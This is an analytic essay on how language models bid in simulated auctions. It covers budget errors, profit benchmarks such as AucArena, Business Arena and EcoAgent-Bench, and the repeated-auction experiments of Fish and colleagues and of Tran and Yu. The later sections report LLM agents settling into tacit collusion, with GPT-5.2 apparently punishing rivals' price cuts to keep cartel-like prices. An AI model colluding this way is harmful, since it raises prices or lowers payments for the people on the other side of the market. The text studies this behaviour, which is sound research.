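Each purchase has two bidding rounds, and only the final bids count. The prompt includes the model's funds, the rule "Do NOT overspend" and a line stating whether its most recent bid was over budget. A model that overspends in the first round can therefore correct itself in the second. The paper describes the shops as maximizing profit, but neither of the prompts it prints includes an instruction to do so.

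Zheng and colleagues don't report how often models overspent, but their sample bid shows how easily a model can overspend. In the sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which earned more than any other model, has $22,500 and bids as follows.

| Item | Units | Bid per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 110 | $51 | $5,610 |
| Item 2 | 110 | $51 | $5,610 |
| Item 3 | 75 | $151 | $11,325 |
| All | 295 | | $22,545 |

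The total is $45 over the limit. The same units would cost $22,250 at the minimum prices, so the model may have chosen quantities that fit the limit at those prices and then added a dollar to each price without rechecking the total. This is a first-round bid, so the error may have done no harm.

The table below shows average results for some of the models over ten runs. Bid efficiency is the number of units a model won divided by the number it bid for, multiplied by the ratio of the minimum price of the units it won to what it paid for them. A model that won every unit it bid for at the minimum price would score 1.

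| Model | Total profit | Share of starting funds | Profit margin on sales | Bid efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $36,589 | 163% | 16.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $26,104 | 116% | 19.0% | 0.80 |
| o3 | $13,368 | 59% | 9.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $10,619 | 47% | 15.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | $7,619 | 34% | 11.7% | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | $7,565 | 34% | 11.0% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $616 | 3% | 7.2% | 0.24 |
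| Qwen3 30B-A3B | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | −$58 | −0.3% | −0.4% | 0.22 |

Eighteen of the twenty models made a profit, but fourteen ended up with less than $3,500. Qwen3 30B-A3B never won anything. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a formatting error that kept it from producing valid bids, so its result is not evidence of how it weighs profit.

The gaps probably exaggerate the differences in skill. A shop that buys well in the first period has more money for the second, so an early advantage grows. Slogans and retail prices also affect profit, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bids. The top three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3, are all reasoning models, but they differ from the rest in many other ways.

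There is also no count of how often models bought too much, but a related measure compares unsold stock with sales. For every 100 units sold over the whole run, Gemini 2.5 Flash held an average of about 55 in stock, compared with 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 for o3. Overbuying barely affects the profit figures, because Zheng and colleagues subtract only the cost of goods sold and charge nothing for storage. A shop that spent all its remaining money on goods it couldn't sell would report the same profit as one that kept the cash, though it would have less to spend in the next auction.

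o3 met 42 percent of the demand directed to it, nearly twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but earned far less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it bid aggressively and gave up margin for volume. The figures don't quite fit this, since dividing profit by margin implies sales of about $138,000 for o3 and $219,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 had a lower margin and lower sales, so it may have met more of its demand mainly because it had less of it.

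### Items that are worth more together

Budgets are harder still to manage when the value of one item depends on winning another, because a bidder can bid sensibly at each step and still lose money. Suppose a left shoe and a right shoe are worth $60 as a pair and nothing separately. A bidder buys the left shoe for $25, expecting the right one to cost about the same, but the price of the right shoe rises to $50. She should still buy it, because losing $15 on the pair is better than losing $25 on one shoe.

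Auctions that allow bids on such bundles are called combinatorial auctions. A bid of $60 for the pair and nothing for either shoe alone removes the risk of ending up with only one. But ten items can form 1,023 bundles, and a bidder would have to decide what each is worth.

*Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, a 2024 workshop paper from the team behind the study by Shah and colleagues, tested language models in combinatorial auctions with simultaneous, sequential and menu-based bidding. The abstract doesn't include results on which format led to better bids or higher profits. Comparing formats is a sensible way to look for budget errors, since the shoe buyer's problem arises when she must commit to one item before she knows the price of the other.

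Other researchers use language models to help with the list of bundles rather than to pursue profit. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), a model asks a simulated bidder questions in ordinary language, infers what the bundles are worth and communicates with the auction on the bidder's behalf. This reduced the communication needed while still allocating the items well. The results concern how accurately the model represents someone else's preferences, so they don't show whether it would save money for the right bundle when bidding for itself.

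### Newer models with money to spend

Current models still often lose money when they have to manage limited capital. In *Business Arena* (2026), 15 frontier models trade in a simulated marketplace. Their average final net worth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51 percent of all runs lost money. Only four models preserved their starting capital in every run. The best expert-designed strategy earned more than twice what the best model earned on average.

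The successful models invested their capital steadily and kept their profit margins, while weaker ones left money idle or sold at prices that left them no profit. Both mistakes resemble those in AucArena, but results in a marketplace also depend on pricing and knowledge of the rules, so the losses can't all be blamed on budgeting.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) better isolates how models respond to a budget, although its models buy information instead of bidding. In one set of tasks, finding the answer requires an expensive research tool and costs about 322 units in total. GPT-5.4 used the tool in none of 115 tasks with a budget of 202, in one with a budget of 370 and in three with a budget of 644. It rarely bought the information it needed, even when its budget was about twice the total cost.

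In another set of tasks, cheap information was enough, but a Gemini model still used the expensive tool in 1.4 percent of them with the two smaller budgets and in 19.4 percent with the largest. In the terms of the three-item example, GPT-5.4 behaved as if the opportunity cost of spending were high even when it had money to spare, while Gemini behaved as if a large budget were itself a reason to spend.

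An experimenter who controlled the rivals could calculate exactly how to bid best in an auction with a fixed budget. Suppose a bidder has $70, the current item is worth $60 to her and the next is worth $80. She knows that the next one will cost $20 or $70 with equal probability. If she skips the current item, she makes $35 on average. If she buys it for $50, she makes $10 now and can still afford the next one at $20, for an average total of $40. At $51 she could no longer afford the next item at either price and would make only $9. She should therefore stay in the bidding up to $50 and then leave. A model that withdrew at once would be too cautious, and one that stayed until $60 would be ignoring its budget. The experimenter could calculate how much money each mistake lost.

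## Repeated auctions: when more profit means leaving the one-shot equilibrium

In a single auction, a bidder who wants profit has no reason to depart from the equilibrium if its rivals follow it. When the same bidders meet repeatedly, they can all earn more by bidding below the equilibrium. Pairs of GPT-4 bidders did this in 2024 when the prompt included a reminder that lower bids bring higher profits, but hardly at all when it included a reminder that higher bids win more often. The low bids could come from pursuing long-run profit, but a habit of bidding below value would produce much the same pattern.

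### Two bidders who both value the item at 10 dollars

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 10 dollars, both know it, and ties are settled at random. If one bids 6, the other can bid 6.01 and make 3.99, so the first would rather bid 6.02, and so on. The outbidding stops only when both bid 10, or a cent or so less, so in equilibrium they earn practically nothing. Bidders could shade their bids in the earlier first-price auctions because rivals might have had lower values, but here each bidder knows the rival's value is just as high.

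If the two bidders meet repeatedly and both bid 2, each wins half the auctions at a profit of 8, for an average of 4 per auction. Either could bid 2.01 and make 7.99 once. But if the other responds by bidding 10 in every later auction, the one who bid 2.01 earns nothing more.

Whether cheating pays depends on how likely another auction is. If each auction leads to another with probability δ, continuing to bid 2 is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth about 8. Bidding 2 is therefore the better choice if δ is above one half. With n bidders, each wins only 1/n of the auctions, and the condition becomes

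δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

so five bidders need a probability of at least 80 percent.

Bidding 2 is then an equilibrium of the repeated game, but so are bidding 10 every time and many bids in between, so theory no longer gives a single benchmark bid. It still gives one if both bidders know which auction is the last. They have no future profit to protect in that auction, so they bid 10. Nothing they do in the auction before it can change that, so they bid 10 there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier auction.

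Economists use the term collusion for an arrangement like bidding 2, and tacit collusion if the bidders never discuss it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which studies language models as sellers, counts sellers as colluding only if they coordinate, openly or tacitly, and their prices are higher than competition would produce. For buyers in an auction, the second condition would be prices lower than competition would produce. Low bids alone meet that condition but don't show that the bidders coordinated.

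### GPT-4 over 300 auctions

For *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 bidders compete in 300 consecutive first-price auctions. Both bidders had the same value, fixed at $1, $3.20 or $10 for the whole run. After each auction, the loser learned the winning bid and the winner learned the lowest bid that would have won, so each could work out the other's bid. Google adopted this kind of feedback when it switched its advertising auctions to first-price rules.

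Each prompt contained the results of up to 100 previous auctions and two text files, one for plans and one for insights. The model rewrote both files every time. The printed prompt doesn't give the number of auctions to be held, so a model can't reason backwards from the last one. It doesn't give the rival's value either, so the models had less information than the two bidders in the example.

Fish and colleagues told every bidder that its "TOP PRIORITY" was to maximize the user's profit in the long run, and encouraged it to explore different strategies. They used two versions of the prompt, which differed in one reminder. One version included the reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits", at least when the bidder wins, and the other that "higher bids will make you more likely to win the auction". They ran each version 12 times, always giving both bidders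 the same one.

The table scales average profits to an item value of 10 dollars. One of the two bidders wins each auction, so subtracting their combined average profit from 10 dollars gives the average winning bid.

| | Average profit per bidder | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single auction | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Reminder that higher bids win more often | 0.06 | 9.88 |
| Reminder that lower bids raise profits | 1.15 | 7.70 |
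| Both bid zero | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Changing the reminder increased profit about 19-fold, although the instructed goal was the same and both reminders are true. Even the more profitable pairs earned less than a quarter of what two bidders could earn if both bid zero.

The reminders probably shifted the models' attention rather than giving them new information. In a similar pricing experiment, Fish and colleagues asked models whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and all 20 answers were yes, even with a prompt that didn't mention it. A bidder that already weighed both sides of the trade-off should gain little from a reminder of one. Every auction prompt included a reminder, so we can't tell whether one reminder lowered the bids, the other raised them, or both.

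These auctions took place in March 2024 with a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. In February 2026, the team repeated its pricing experiment, but not the auctions, with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Two sellers compete for customers over 300 periods, and cutting the price corresponds to raising the bid in an auction. GPT-5.2's average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 in the one-period equilibrium and 33.75 if a monopolist set both prices. A strong reasoning model can therefore also end up well away from the one-shot equilibrium and earn more as a result.

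### Three ways to arrive at a low bid

If two bidders with a value of 10 both keep bidding 5, each makes 2.50 per auction. Either could bid 5.01 and make 4.99. A bidder may stay at 5 because it expects the rival to retaliate against a higher bid. Staying at 5 for that reason would be tacit collusion and a sensible way to pursue long-run profit. But the bidder may also have failed to notice that it could make more by bidding 5.01.

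GPT-4 could have earned its profits under the lower-payment reminder without expecting retaliation. Two bidders who always bid 77 percent of their value would earn 1.15 each, exactly what GPT-4 earned. GPT-4o, a later model, bid 82 percent of its value in single first-price auctions, where there are no later rounds to consider. The other reminder brought GPT-4's bids close to full value, so any such habit can't be entirely fixed, but the wording may simply change how far below its value the model bids.

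Low bids can also be the best choice in a single auction if the rival is unpredictable. Suppose a rival who is still exploring is equally likely to bid anything from 5 to 10. A bid of b then earns an average profit of (10 − b) × (b − 5)/5, which peaks at 1.25 when b is 7.50. That is close to GPT-4's average, and the bidder needs no plan beyond the current auction.

The example prompt in Fish and colleagues' paper shows that low bids can start in the first auction. The bidder, whose value was $1, won that auction with a bid of $0.90 and learned that $0.30 would have been enough. In the second auction it bid $0.40 and lost to a bid of $0.50. The rival's opening bid of about $0.30 can't have been a response to earlier bids, because there was no history yet.

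The models' written plans offer some evidence that the models consider retaliation, though only in the pricing experiment. Fish and colleagues found that replacing a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war raised the next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

### Making one bidder cheat

A better test is to change one bid and see how the rival responds. Suppose both bidders have been bidding 5, and the experimenter changes one bid to 6 for a single auction. The table shows what the rival would bid next.

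| How the rival bids | Next bid |
|---|---|
| Habit | 5.00 |
| Seeks profit in the next auction only, and expects another 6 | 6.01 |
| Punishes cheating | up to 10.00, perhaps for several auctions |

Raising a bid after a rival raises theirs doesn't prove that the bidder is punishing the rival, since 6.01 is also the most profitable reply if the rival bids 6 again. A bid of 10 is stronger evidence, because it can't earn anything in that auction and makes sense only as a way to deter cheating and protect later profits. A return to 5 afterwards would be further evidence of punishment.

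Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, built such a test for pricing and for a trading market. They copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare the rival's next moves in the two versions. Both versions use the same random seeds, so any difference should come from the forced cut, apart from some noise in models they can only access over the internet. A seller maximizing only current profit would partly match a price cut, so they count only a larger response as punishment.

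Under the protocol that Fish and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's forced 10 percent price cut, while a seller maximizing current profit would have followed only 37 percent of it. GPT-5.2 no longer matched the cut in full when told that only the current period counts, which suggests that it was protecting future profits. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the one-period equilibrium level. Of the nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, though some of the others wrote about price wars or retaliation.

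A model's strategy is hard to infer from its profit, as two small models trained by Tran and Yu show. One had learned to price against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that often undercut it. When each played against a copy of itself, the pairs earned 1.50 and 1.49 times the equilibrium profit. When one model in the first pair was forced to cut its price, its rival did not respond and the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut and the cut lost money, although only four of nine training runs produced a pair that behaved this way.

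Another test is to vary how much the bidders care about the future. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), patient agents settle on prices above the competitive level and short-sighted ones price competitively. The effect was weak with five patient agents, as we would expect from the condition on δ. By contrast, Fish and colleagues found that telling models to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689. Their instruction didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and a bidder who values next week's dollar at 95 cents still has good reason to collude.

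The distinction may matter less for competition policy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* points out that authorities can't verify how executives reason either, and act on conduct instead. The distinction does matter for whether models bid optimally, because a model that bids low out of habit, and happens to profit from it, would keep bidding low against a rival that took advantage of it.

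### Fifteen rounds with new values

Shah and colleagues also tested repeated auctions, but with a different task. Groups of GPT-4o bidders, instructed to maximize long-run profit, played 15 rounds with new values each round. Each bidder saw its own past values and profits, and everyone's past bids. The prompt included an instruction to learn from this history, but also a reminder that "the values are redrawn independently each round".

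Practice didn't help. First-price SMAD stayed at 25.2 percent, and the small rise in second-price auctions could easily have been chance. Tests also showed no gradual trend over the 15 rounds.

This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, because bidders have to learn different things in the two designs. With a fixed value, a bidder can look for a single good bid. If 7 keeps winning, it can try 6.50. When the value changes between auctions, the bidder has to learn a rule for choosing a bid based on the value. Losing with a bid of 18 on a value of 27 doesn't directly show what to bid when the value is 40.

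A bidder who only looks at its own profits also learns little from 15 rounds. Against two rivals who follow the two-thirds rule, bidding 82 percent of value instead of two thirds lowers its average profit by 1.13 per auction. But a bidder following the rule loses two auctions in three, and its average profit over 15 rounds typically varies by about 1.56 through luck alone. GPT-4o could have done better by using its rivals' past bids to work out what lower bids would have earned. The flat scores suggest that it didn't do this, or didn't act on the results.

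The new values also make collusion harder. If a rival bids 20, the others can't tell whether her value is 60 percent higher and she is cheating, or her value is high and she is keeping to a low-bid arrangement. The rules also give the number of rounds, so the argument that works backward from the last auction applies. In theory, the one-shot benchmark is still the equilibrium in every round, but it no longer gives the bidders the most they could earn together.

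### Why distance from the benchmark stops working

Suppose three bidders with values between 0 and 49 all bid the same share of their values in every round. The bidder with the highest value still wins, so lowering that share moves money from the seller to the bidders.

| All three bid | Average profit per bidder | SMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | 0.00 | 50% |
| 82% of value | 2.21 | 23% |
| Two thirds of value | 4.08 | 0% |
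| One third of value | 8.17 | 50% |

Bidders who give away all their profit get the same score as bidders who double the equilibrium profit. The GPT-4 auctions have the same problem. The average winning bid was about 1 percent from the equilibrium with the reminder about winning more often and 23 percent away with the reminder about lower payments, but the bidders earned 19 times as much with the reminder about lower payments.

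Distance from the one-shot equilibrium is therefore a valid measure of profit seeking only in one-shot auctions. In repeated auctions, profit alone isn't a sufficient measure either, because it also depends on whether the rival bids low.

An experimenter could solve this by scripting the rival. If each item is worth 10 to the model, one scripted rival would always bid 5. Another would bid 5 until the model bid more, then bid 10 for the next ten auctions before returning to 5. Against the rival that never reacts, the model should bid 5.01 every time and make 4.99 per auction. Against the rival that punishes, bidding 5 makes 2.50 per auction, while bidding 5.01 whenever possible makes 4.99 once every 11 auctions, or about 0.45 per auction. A model that pursues long-run profit should try 5.01, adjust to each rival's response, and end up bidding differently against the two, while a model that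 habitually bids half its value would bid 5 against both.
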